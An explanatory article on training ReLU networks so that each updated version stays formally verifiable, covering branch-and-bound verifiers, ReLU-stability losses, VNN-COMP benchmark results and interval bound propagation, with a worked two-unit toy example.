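# Training neural networks so that each new version can still be formally verified

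## What it means to prove something about a network, and why an update voids the proof

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves facts about programs. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody chose to try. Engineers want that assurance for networks that steer aircraft or read medical scans, because an image classifier can give a different answer when a few pixels change by an amount too small to see.

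Such a proof concerns one particular function, with all its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held fixed. Another training step usually changes nearly all the weights, producing a different function that the old proof does not cover. Developers retrain and fine-tune often, so a guarantee that took hours to compute can become void the same afternoon. Several lines of research therefore try to train networks so that a verifier can formally verify each new version with little computation, or so that the old proof still applies. The same methods bear on the more speculative question of whether anyone could require a self-modifying system to remain provable at every step.

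### A network, a box of inputs and a claim

Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, which compute in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" if its sum is positive, in which case it outputs the sum unchanged, and "off" otherwise, in which case it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, because only additions and multiplications by constants remain. Verification is difficult because we don't know in advance which units are on.

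A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

```
h1 = x1 + x2
h2 = x1 − x2
margin = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) − 0.5
```

The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, so the network classifies an input correctly whenever the margin is positive.

A network is locally robust at an input if it gives every input within a set distance the same, correct label. The distance is the perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value (for images, often 8/255 of the pixel range). Since the limit applies to each value separately, the allowed inputs form a box. For the input (1, 0) and ε = 0.5, x1 runs from 0.5 to 1.5, x2 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and the claim is that the margin is positive for all inputs in this box. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue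 in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the box includes points that appear in no data set. They also list other kinds of property, including one from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is straight ahead and closing.

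Two percentages summarise a classifier in this field. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved locally robust at the stated radius. If a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and a verifier proves 60 of those robust, natural accuracy is 90% and certified accuracy is 60%. Of the other 30 correctly labelled images, some can be mislabelled after a small change, and the verifier lacked the time or precision to prove the rest robust. Certified accuracy therefore never exceeds the true share of robust inputs, and a better verifier can raise it without any change to the weights.

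### Checking the small network

Over the box, x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither h1 nor h2 can fall below zero, and both units stay on. Each reaches zero at a corner, where on and off give the same value. The ReLUs can therefore be removed, x2 cancels, and the margin equals 2·x1 − 0.5. This is smallest at x1 = 0.5, where it equals 0.5, so a single case proves that the network is locally robust at (1, 0).

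A verifier is a program that searches for such arguments automatically. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample, which is an input in the box on which the property fails. An incomplete verifier is sound and faster, but it may fail to prove a property that is true. The crudest incomplete method bounds each unit separately, and it fails on the small network. ReLU(h1) and ReLU(h2) can each be zero, so the method proves only that the margin is at least −0.5, even though no input in the box makes both units zero at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same pair of sums to show why a tighter method called CROWN does better. CROWN expresses its bounds as linear formulas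 in the original inputs, so x2 cancels, as it does in a calculation by hand.

### One small update

Suppose a training step then subtracts 0.2 from the first unit, so that h1 = x1 + x2 − 0.2. Over the same box, h1 now ranges from −0.2 to 1.8. The unit is on for some allowed inputs and off for others, which makes it an unstable ReLU, and the formula 2·x1 − 0.5 no longer describes the network. An exact check has to treat the on and off cases separately.

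When the unit is on, the margin is 2·x1 − 0.7, which is at least 0.3. When it is off, the margin is x1 − x2 − 0.5. In that case x2 is at most 0.2 − x1, so x1 − x2 is at least 2·x1 − 0.2, which is at least 0.8, and the margin is again at least 0.3.

The property still holds after the update, but the easy proof no longer works. A larger update would have broken the property too. If the update had subtracted 0.6 instead, then at the input (0.5, 0.1), h1 would be 0, h2 would be 0.4, and the margin would be −0.1. The original proof doesn't show which update is harmless and which is harmful, because neither bias appears in it.

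The two-case argument is a small example of branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure as a search tree. At the root, no unstable unit has been fixed on or off, and the verifier computes bounds that are quick to compute. If these don't settle the question, it picks an unstable unit, creates one subproblem with the unit on and one with it off, and computes bounds again under the added constraint. A branch closes when its bounds rule out any violation, and the proof is complete when every branch closes. The search ends early if the verifier finds an input that violates the property.

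A verifier can sometimes handle an unstable unit without splitting. Because max(0, z) is never less than z, the verifier can replace ReLU(h1) with h1, which shows that the margin of the updated network is at least 2·x1 − 0.7, and therefore at least 0.3. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, looks for the best replacement of this kind by adjusting a slope between 0 and 1 for each unstable unit. In this example, slope 1 gives the exact minimum, while slope 0 gives a lower bound of −0.5, which is too low to be useful. When several layers contain many unstable units, the slack in these bounds accumulates and the verifier has to branch.

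### Why the general problem is hard

With n unstable units there can be 2ⁿ cases to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their Reluplex algorithm on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. The algorithm extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear constraints, and splits on a unit only when it has to. It could ignore many of the ReLUs in these networks, and it proved several properties at a time when dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units.

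They also argued that the worst case is unavoidable, because deciding whether some allowed input produces a given kind of output is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no known algorithm solves every instance of one in polynomial time. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute "not x" as 1 − x and a clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which equals 1 if any alternative is true and 0 if none is. A last unit adds up the clauses, and the question becomes whether that sum can reach the number of clauses. A verifier that always answered quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

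The original proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. A network's inputs are real numbers, and the extra units that Katz and colleagues had added to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also changed the solution to be checked from an input, whose decimal expansion might be very long, to the on-or-off state of every ReLU. Fixing those states leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

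Their version shows that the hardness persists for networks with one layer and a single output, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded treatment, extends it to networks built from ReLUs alone. The expanded paper also has a corollary that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. A ReLU that is stable over the box acts as a linear unit, so only unstable ReLUs count toward that limit. Ten unstable ReLUs give at most 1,024 linear programs. A large network therefore avoids the worst case if training leaves it with few unstable ReLUs over the boxes being verified.

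### What verifiers manage today

The best public measure of verification tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 additional benchmarks, and observed that the strongest have converged on linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors, inside branch and bound. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with a fast way of handling splits. Its results varied across the benchmarks.

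| Benchmark (Kaulen and colleagues) | Parameters | Queries settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13 thousand | 186 (100%) |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4 thousand | 1,080 (100%) |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 175 (87.5%) |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 (64.5%) |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68–76 thousand | 125 (62.5%) |
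| VGGNet16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 (100%) |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGGNet16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, so a perfect score on 18 queries does not mean that the tool can certify such a network against every small change to a whole image. The transformers are much smaller but much harder to verify. Their designers had cut them to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The designers had also removed the images that a simple bound settles or a standard attack breaks, so the 62.5% result covers only the harder images that remained. The safeNLP networks are classifiers with 128 hidden units that take a numerical summary of a sentence as input. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the summary.

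The number of images that can be proved robust also depends on the tool. On the CIFAR-100 networks, α,β-CROWN proved 100 images robust, while PyRAT, a tool from the French research agency CEA, proved 61 under the same time limit.

One benchmark in the set isolates the effect that the toy update produced. ReluSplitter takes a network and a property and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units. In the toy network, h2 runs from 0 to 2 over the box, so ReLU(h2) equals ReLU(h2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − h2) + 1 there. Substituting the second expression for the first replaces a stable unit with two unstable ones without changing any output over the box. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the queries and PyRAT 35%, although PyRAT had settled 99.5% of the queries on ACAS Xu, one of the mixture's four sources. How easily a verifier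 can prove something therefore depends on how the weights encode the function as well as on the function itself, and nothing in ordinary training favors an encoding that is easy to verify.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take about 4 GB, before the verifier stores any bounds. They split the weights across two graphics processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks and left the bounds bit-for-bit identical. A more aggressive scheme halved peak memory but loosened the bounds, by hundreds on a six-layer network. During branch and bound, the slopes that α-CROWN stores for each unit used the most memory, and splitting the weights does not reduce their size.

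*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to video classifiers, graph networks and fairness properties, and can check a network while its weights vary within small intervals. For problems too large for exact analysis, it offers a sampling method with only a probabilistic guarantee.

Verifiers are programs, so bugs can make them unsound. One 2025 benchmark contains 50 queries, each with a hidden counterexample, so any claim of proof is wrong. Kaulen and colleagues report that NeuralSAT, which took second place overall, claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18. Rounding can also affect results, and the organisers found counterexamples that violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) responded by replaying each counterexample in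 a fixed software environment, though they concede that borderline cases may still depend on the implementation. Strictly, a proof in exact arithmetic applies to an idealised network, which differs slightly from the program that runs. α,β-CROWN came first again in the 2026 contest, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

### Verifiable model classes and three ways to stay inside one

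These results suggest a more modest goal than a verifier that can handle any network. A verifiable model class is a set of models, fixed in advance, for which a given verifier can prove or disprove a given property within a given budget. A model in the class may violate the property, but the verifier will then find a counterexample within the budget. The class depends on the verifier, the property and the budget, and it grows as tools improve. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools now settle all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

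Designers can define the class by architecture, for instance by capping the number of ReLUs, or by weights, for instance by requiring that few units be unstable over the boxes of interest. The two toy networks have the same architecture, but the class "both hidden units on throughout the box" contains the original and excludes its successor. Designers can also restrict updates, so that a model belongs to the class only if allowed steps lead to it from a version already proved. Each restriction may exclude networks that would have performed better. The whole approach depends on how much better, which has to be measured.

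Without some such restriction, the verifier must start over after every update, although some methods reuse earlier work. Elsaleh and colleagues made verification up to 1.9 times faster by reusing information from one query in the next, but on an unchanged network. They also cite earlier methods that transfer proofs or resume an old search tree.

A developer can train every version to be easy to verify. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards stable units, or training on interval bounds, can produce a network that takes little computation to verify. In the toy case, this training might have given h1 a bias of +0.3. The unit would then never fall below 0.3 in the box, so a later step of −0.2 would leave it on.

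Another approach is to return the network to a provable class after each update. The training step is unconstrained, and a correction then moves the weights to a nearby point in the class. For the toy network, the correction would set the bias of h1 back to zero, which would restore the one-case proof but also discard whatever the network had learned from the update.

The remaining strategy uses a single proof to certify a whole region of weights in advance, then keeps updates inside that region. Let b be the amount subtracted from h1. Replacing ReLU(h1) with h1 shows that the margin is at least 0.5 − b, so it is at least 0.1 for every b from 0 to 0.4. Training can move b anywhere in that interval without a new proof, but b must stay within it even if a value outside would fit the data better.

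## Training for stable ReLUs so that an exact verifier finishes

Researchers had usually trained a network first and tried to verify it afterwards. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) proposed planning the two steps together, which they called co-design. Training should produce a robust network that an exact verifier (their term for a complete one) can check quickly.

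They started with a small network for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They used adversarial training, in which each step searches the box around an image for the most damaging change and then trains on the changed image. The network looked robust, since it still classified 95% of the test images correctly under a strong attack that follows gradients in search of counterexamples. But when they ran the fastest exact verifier they knew on 100 images, with a limit of one hour per image, it proved the network robust on 19, found counterexamples for 4 and ran out of time on the other 77.

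### What slows the solver down

That verifier turns each query into a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables may take only the values 0 and 1. Take the toy unit h1 after its update, when its lower bound is −0.2 and its upper bound is 1.8. Write y for its output and a for a switch that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

```
y ≥ 0        y ≤ 1.8·a
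y ≥ h1       y ≤ h1 + 0.2·(1 − a)
```

Setting a = 1 forces y = h1, and a = 0 forces y = 0. A stable unit is linear and needs no switch. Each unstable unit adds a switch and can double the number of cases, so stabilising some of them reduces the worst case by a multiplicative factor, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes. Xiao and colleagues expected a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

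Weight sparsity, meaning that many weights are exactly zero, also helps by making each step of the solver's search faster. The constraint for each unit has one term for every nonzero weight that feeds it, and the solver has to process these constraints repeatedly.

Small weights also reduce the number of switches. If every input can move by ε, a weighted sum of the inputs can move by ε times the total absolute size of its weights. For h1 = x1 + x2 and ε = 0.5, the sum can move by 1 in either direction, compared with 0.5 if the second weight were removed. A narrower range is less likely to include zero. *ℓ1 regularization*, which adds a small multiple of the total absolute size of the weights to the training loss, therefore makes a network both sparser and more stable. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites both effects but studies ℓ1 regularization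 because it is widely used, and notes that a loss aimed directly at stability speeds up verification more.

### From a sign condition to a loss

Nobody can test a unit at every point of the box, so a verifier computes an upper bound u and a lower bound l on the unit's input and compares their signs. The product sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 if the signs agree and −1 if they differ, so training could in principle maximise this product over all units. Gradient descent cannot use it, however, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at its jump. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth function of the product u·l and added a minus sign, since training minimises its loss:

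```
RS loss = −tanh(1 + u·l)
```

Tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The product u·l is negative for an unstable unit and zero or positive for a stable one. Adding 1 to u·l moves the steepest part of the curve to u·l = −1, so the gradient is strongest among units that are still unstable.

On the toy network, h1 has u = 2 and l = 0 before the update, and its loss is −tanh(1), or about −0.76. After the update, u = 1.8 and l = −0.2, and the loss rises to −tanh(0.64), or about −0.56. There, a small increase in the unit's bias lowers the loss by about 1.09 times the increase, so gradient descent raises the bias unless the classification loss has a larger gradient in the opposite direction. The loss keeps falling after the unit becomes stable, reaching about −0.93 at a bias of +0.3, so training also adds the spare room that keeps a unit on through a later update.

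The formula has two weaknesses. Its gradient is almost zero for a badly unstable unit, such as one with u = 3 and l = −3. It also gives a unit with u = 0.18 and l = −0.02 a score of −0.760, almost the same as a stable unit whose lower bound is exactly zero, although the solver still has to give the unstable unit a switch.

During training the bounds come from interval arithmetic, which adds up each weight multiplied by the worst end of its input's range. The resulting ranges can be too wide but never too narrow, so the penalty applies to every unstable unit and to some stable ones. In the third layer of one MNIST network, the exact verifier found 32 unstable units on average, compared with 70 under plain interval arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues reduced the 70 to 43 by substituting the formulas of always-on units into the next layer, which is the same cancellation that removed x2 from the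 toy margin.

### What each step bought on MNIST

Xiao and colleagues added their techniques one at a time at ε = 0.1, a tenth of the pixel range. Their "provable adversarial accuracy" is certified accuracy with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Training (Xiao and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.1) | Natural accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Certified accuracy | Average solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
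| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 regularization | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 21.99 s |
| + pruning of small weights | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 11.71 s |
| + pruning of ReLUs | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 6.43 s |
| + RS loss | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers 100 images with a one-hour limit, and the others cover all 10,000 test images. Queries that time out count toward the average at the full time limit, so the fall from 2,970 to 22 seconds partly reflects the second row's shorter limit. The shorter limit does not explain the rise in certified accuracy from 19% to 82%, since giving the verifier less time can only lower that figure.

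Weight pruning sets every weight with magnitude below 0.001 to zero. This nearly halved the solve time but left the number of unstable units almost unchanged, which shows that sparsity itself speeds up solving. ReLU pruning removes units that rarely switch. Xiao and colleagues replaced a unit with zero if fewer than 10% of the training images turned it on, and with the identity if fewer than 10% turned it off.

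The claim that ReLU stability makes verification 4 to 13 times faster comes from comparing the last two rows, and from the same comparison at larger radii. The control network also has ℓ1 regularization and both kinds of pruning, so the RS loss is the only difference. Solve time fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds at ε = 0.1, from 9.41 to 1.13 at 0.2 and from 11.80 to 2.78 at 0.3, while natural accuracy fell by 0.26, 0.30 and 0.42 points. These times exclude the time the verifier takes to compute bounds and build the program. With that included, the time per image at ε = 0.1 falls from about 16 to 5.5 seconds, a factor of roughly three.

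The worst-case formula also overstates the benefit. Removing 177 unstable units divides the theoretical number of cases by 2¹⁷⁷, but the solver got only 13 times faster. Xiao and colleagues observed that some queries with few switches still took a long time, and they could not identify which other properties of a network make its programs hard to solve. Increasing the weight on the loss made verification faster still. One network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as its control and took 1/65 of the time to verify, but its natural accuracy was one percentage point lower.

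### CIFAR-10 and the price of stability

CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten categories, is much harder. At ε = 2/255 the RS loss made solving 1.6 times faster, but it raised certified accuracy only from 45.53% to 45.93% and lowered natural accuracy from 64.64% to 61.12%. At 8/255 it raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered natural accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%.

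The gain at 8/255 came from the verifier finishing more often, and the network itself may have become less robust. An attack showed that the control network was robust on at most 31.28% of images, and the verifier's counterexamples showed that the stabilised network was robust on at most 22.74%. The true figure is therefore between 7% and 31% for the control and between 20% and 23% for the stabilised network. The stabilised network is better for someone who needs a proof, but the control might have been better for someone who only cares how often an attacker succeeds.

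Network size was also a problem. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a larger network resisted attacks better than the small one (93.25% against 92.05%), but the verifier certified only 59.60% of its images, against 80.68%. Even in 2018 the method did not lead on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues list a competing certified-training method that had both higher certified accuracy (53.89%) and higher natural accuracy (68.28%) at ε = 2/255. All these results are now dated, since they come from a general-purpose solver on eight processor cores, without the graphics processors that the leading tools now use.

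### Does it work with any training and any verifier?

Xiao and colleagues presented the approach as universal, meaning that a developer can add it to any training procedure and any exact verifier should then run faster. This would be useful because certified training at the time tied a network to one way of checking it. When researchers trained a network with one such method and checked it with another's procedure, the certified share fell below 10%. Stable units should help every verifier that has to split cases, but the experiments by Xiao and colleagues used only one training method, adversarial training, and one verifier.

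Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, ran a much broader test with three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum) and three network architectures. They paired each of three methods, the RS loss and two of their own, with six ways of estimating which units are unstable, giving 18 combinations and 36,450 verification runs. One of their methods, Bias Shaping, moves a unit's bias by exactly the distance to the nearer stable state. For the toy unit with bounds −0.2 and 1.8, it would add 0.2, undoing the update. The other, Stable Pruning, sets the weights of nearly-off units to zero and lets further training repair the damage.

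They found that tools in the 2022 verification competition had solved 89% of the queries within 30 seconds, nearly all of them with coarse bounds or simple attacks, which left little for stability to improve. They therefore chose radii near the point where proofs and counterexamples are about equally common.

The universality claim held up in part, since training for stable ReLUs also helped other verifiers. With the best combinations, verifiers solved up to 5.92 times as many problems and ran up to 14 times faster, with no loss of natural accuracy. The 14-fold speedup came from MN-BaB on a network with two layers of 256 units, and nnenum gained up to a factor of five on a six-layer network. The gains were modest on a convolutional network whose units were mostly stable already. The best way of estimating instability changed with the verifier and the network, so a developer has to search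 for the right combination. The most precise estimator made training more than five times slower when used with the RS loss.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found a sharper limit in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. They trained MNIST networks for ε = 0.3 and checked them with α,β-CROWN. On a network with 1.9 million parameters trained with the RS loss, the verifier proved 86.0% of properties at ε = 0.1, but only 1.5% at 0.2 and none at 0.3. Their own method, which doesn't use interval bounds, searches the box around each image for the point whose pattern of unit inputs differs most from the image's, then trains the network to make the two patterns similar. With this method, the verifier proved 96.6% at ε = 0.1 and 46.3% at 0.2, but it also failed at 0.3. Combining the two methods worked best, with 88.5% proved at 0.2 and 38.9% at 0.3, and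 lowered natural accuracy by half a point.

Part of the gap probably comes from the settings. Liu and colleagues' RS network with 0.17 million parameters reached 3.9% at ε = 0.3, whereas Xiao and colleagues had certified 80.68% of MNIST images at that radius with a small network, a tuned loss weight, ℓ1 regularization and pruning. A method this sensitive to tuning is awkward for anyone who must retrain often.

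Work on stability losses has continued outside verification. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) trains networks that stand in for a complicated system inside an optimization problem. The solver has to handle the same on/off ReLU choices as an exact verifier, and the proposed loss penalises the average distance by which units miss being stable.

### Changing a network after training

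A developer can make an already trained network easier to verify without retraining it. *VNN* (Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar, 2023) solves a linear program for each layer in turn. The program minimizes the total absolute size of the weights and biases while requiring that, for every input in a validation set, each unit keeps its on-or-off state, its value stays within a set tolerance, and the label does not change.

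On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, at ε = 0.03, the incomplete verifier ERAN proved 0.5% of 200 test images robust before the change and 38% after it. Baninajjar and colleagues report this as a 76-fold gain, but the baseline is a single image. Their test with Marabou, a complete verifier, is better evidence about the method. They ran 1,800 queries on the smallest network, with a limit of 600 seconds each. Marabou timed out on 954 queries for the original network and 288 for the modified one. In 269 cases the modified network was provably robust where the original had a counterexample, and the opposite never happened, so the change improved the function as well as its encoding.

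The conditions apply only to the validation inputs, and accuracy on other inputs can fall. On classifiers that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings, average natural accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%, although on heartbeat classifiers it rose slightly, from 91.5% to 92.0%. With a tolerance of 30%, the accuracy of a large MNIST network dropped from above 90% to 80%. Pruning by weight size without these conditions did not make a set of public MNIST networks any easier to verify. Xiao and colleagues got a different result when they pruned after ℓ1 regularization had pushed many weights close to zero.

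*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) objects that all such methods verify a network other than the original. Its tool, VeriStable, leaves the weights unchanged and looks for units that become stable during the search, once earlier splits have narrowed the set of inputs. The objection matters if the original is already in use, but less so when every update produces a new network anyway, because a developer can make stabilising the last stage of the update. Xiao and colleagues did something close to this on CIFAR-10, where they used the RS loss only for the last fifth of training, to save time. The linear programs took between 40 and 618 seconds per MNIST network, which is also short enough to run them after each update. But none of these experiments updated one network repeatedly, so they don't show how much accuracy repeated stabilising would lose.

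### Removing the kink

Replacing a ReLU with a straight line ensures that it cannot be unstable. *Linearity grafting* does this for selected units, then trains the slope and offset of each line. Earlier work selected units that were often unstable and had little effect on the output. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) instead selects often-unstable units with the widest ranges and largest outgoing weights, because these loosen the next layer's bounds the most.

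They also replaced the RS loss with a slope loss, which pushes the ratio u/(u − l) away from ½ toward 0 or 1. This ratio is the slope of the line that bounds an unstable ReLU from above. For the toy unit after its update, it is 1.8/2, or 0.9. It would also be 0.9 for the narrow unit with bounds −0.02 and 0.18, which the RS loss hardly distinguishes from a stable one.

The largest network they tested has 17 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as the small networks of 2018. They checked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255 with α,β-CROWN and a 300-second limit.

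| Training (Han and Kim, 17 million parameters) | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable units | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 89.56% | 0.20% | 17.32% | 160 s |
| Earlier grafting with RS loss | 75.50% | 25.50% | 8.44% | 181 s |
| New grafting with slope loss | 68.86% | 51.40% | 1.21% | 31 s |

Certified accuracy rose from almost zero to half the test set, while natural accuracy fell by more than 20 points. On MNIST, the method reached 81.8% certified accuracy, below the older method's 95.3%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network reached 21.40% certified and 49.81% natural accuracy. Xiao and colleagues had reached 20.27% and 40.45% at that radius seven years earlier, so most of the gain there was in natural accuracy.

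Han and Kim also compared their grafting, without the slope loss, with certified training on a small CIFAR-10 network at perturbation radius 2/255. Training with grafting took 39 minutes and gave 51.6% certified accuracy and 73.2% natural accuracy. A certified-training method from the CTBench library, which puts the computed bounds on the output into the loss, took 184 minutes and gave 58.3% certified accuracy and 71.0% natural accuracy.

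## Interval bound propagation and the training objectives built on it

A stability loss shortens the verifier's search but doesn't bound the worst-case output. Certified training computes a bound on the margin over the whole box for each training image, then uses gradient descent to reduce a loss based on that bound, so that the finished network is easier to verify. The bound must be fast to compute because training recomputes it for every image at every step. Most current methods use the fastest one, interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer.

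### Passing a box through the network

Researchers knew interval arithmetic as a crude way to check networks, and earlier results suggested that certified training needed something more expensive. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that a carefully tuned version could train large networks and beat the more elaborate methods at most radii. They describe the range of each unit by its centre μ and its radius r, the distance from the centre to either end. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, followed by a ReLU, the rule is:

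```
centre:  μ' = W·μ + b
radius:  r' = |W|·r
ReLU:    [μ' − r', μ' + r']  →  [max(0, μ' − r'), max(0, μ' + r')]
```

The centre of the interval passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, because each incoming value might lie at whichever end of its interval moves the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two ends of its input interval gives the exact range of its output. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

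In the toy network, the box around (1, 0) has centre (1, 0) and radius (0.5, 0.5). Both hidden units get centre 1 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so each ranges from 0 to 2, and the ReLUs leave these ranges unchanged. The margin then has centre 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. This is the same loose bound as in the first check of the toy network, and it is 1 below the true minimum of 0.5.

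With more than two labels, there is one margin for each wrong label. The simplest way to bound these margins is to bound each label's score separately and subtract, but this lets a unit that both scores depend on take a different value in each. If the correct score is h + 1 and a wrong score is h, with h between 0 and 2, the lower bound on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1, although the margin is always 1. Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the subtraction, so that h cancels before they bound the margin.

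The *verified loss* is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, evaluated at these lower bounds on the margins. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores and grows as margins shrink, so the verified loss is a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss in the box. With two labels and a margin m, cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For the toy network it is 0.20 at the unperturbed input, 0.47 at the worst input in the box and 0.97 at the IBP bound, so the verified loss is about twice the worst-case loss.

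### The same function with different weights

Now rewrite the toy network so that both hidden units equal x1:

```
h1 = x1
h2 = x1
margin = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) − 0.5
```

Over the box, x1 is always positive, so the margin is 2·x1 − 0.5, as before. Each hidden unit now has centre 1 and radius 0.5, the margin has centre 1.5 and radius 1, and the IBP lower bound is 0.5. The proof that failed on the original weights succeeds on these, although the two networks give the same margin for every input in the box. As with the networks that ReluSplitter rewrites, provability depends on the weights as well as on the function. Here the difference affects only a verifier as crude as IBP, since an exact one would prove both versions without splitting into cases.

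Gradient descent on the verified loss can find the second set of weights from the first. Let h1 = x1 + a·x2 and h2 = x1 − a·x2, so that a = 1 gives the original network and a = 0 the rewritten one. The function on the box is the same for every a between 0 and 1, so the ordinary and adversarial losses don't depend on a. But the IBP bound is 0.5 − a, so the verified loss falls steadily as a shrinks.

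This pressure has a drawback outside the box. At the input (0, 1), the original network has a margin of 0.5 and the rewritten one has a margin of −0.5, because the rewritten network ignores x2. If x2 had helped to classify other images, training would have discarded it to tighten a bound on a property that already held. Researchers call this *over-regularization*, meaning that the loss pushes the weights further than robustness requires.

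Every weight adds its absolute value, times the radius of the unit it comes from, to the radius of the unit it feeds. The verified loss therefore acts like an ℓ1 penalty that is heavier on connections from units with larger radii. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of IBP-trained networks were extremely sparse. They concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, so larger networks are often preferable.

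The loss also rewards switching units off, because a unit that stays off over the whole box outputs exactly zero and adds no slack to the next layer. But that unit also carries no information and passes no gradient back. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that IBP training leaves far more units permanently off than permanently on, and that a shorter training schedule makes the imbalance worse.

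### Why training starts with a tiny box

The toy network also shows how IBP training can stall. At a = 1 and ε = 0.5, the lower bound of each hidden unit is zero. Training software usually treats the slope of a ReLU at that point as zero, so the verified loss has no gradient in a and the weights don't change. With a above 1, the lower bounds are negative and the gradient is also zero. At ε = 0.25, each lower bound is 0.75 − 0.25·a, which is 0.5 at a = 1, and gradient descent reduces a. By the time ε is raised to 0.5, a can be below 1, where the gradient is nonzero.

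Gowal and colleagues therefore increase ε from 0 to its target during training. They also mix the verified loss with the ordinary one:

```
loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss)
```

Training starts at κ = 1 and reduces κ to 0.5 or 0. The CIFAR-10 networks trained without perturbation for 5,000 steps, then with ε and κ changing gradually over the next 50,000, for a total of 100,000 steps, or about 3,200 passes through the data. The final training radius was 10% above the radius to be certified. The schedule for ε is essential. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network trained without it got above 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network gets by labelling every digit "1".

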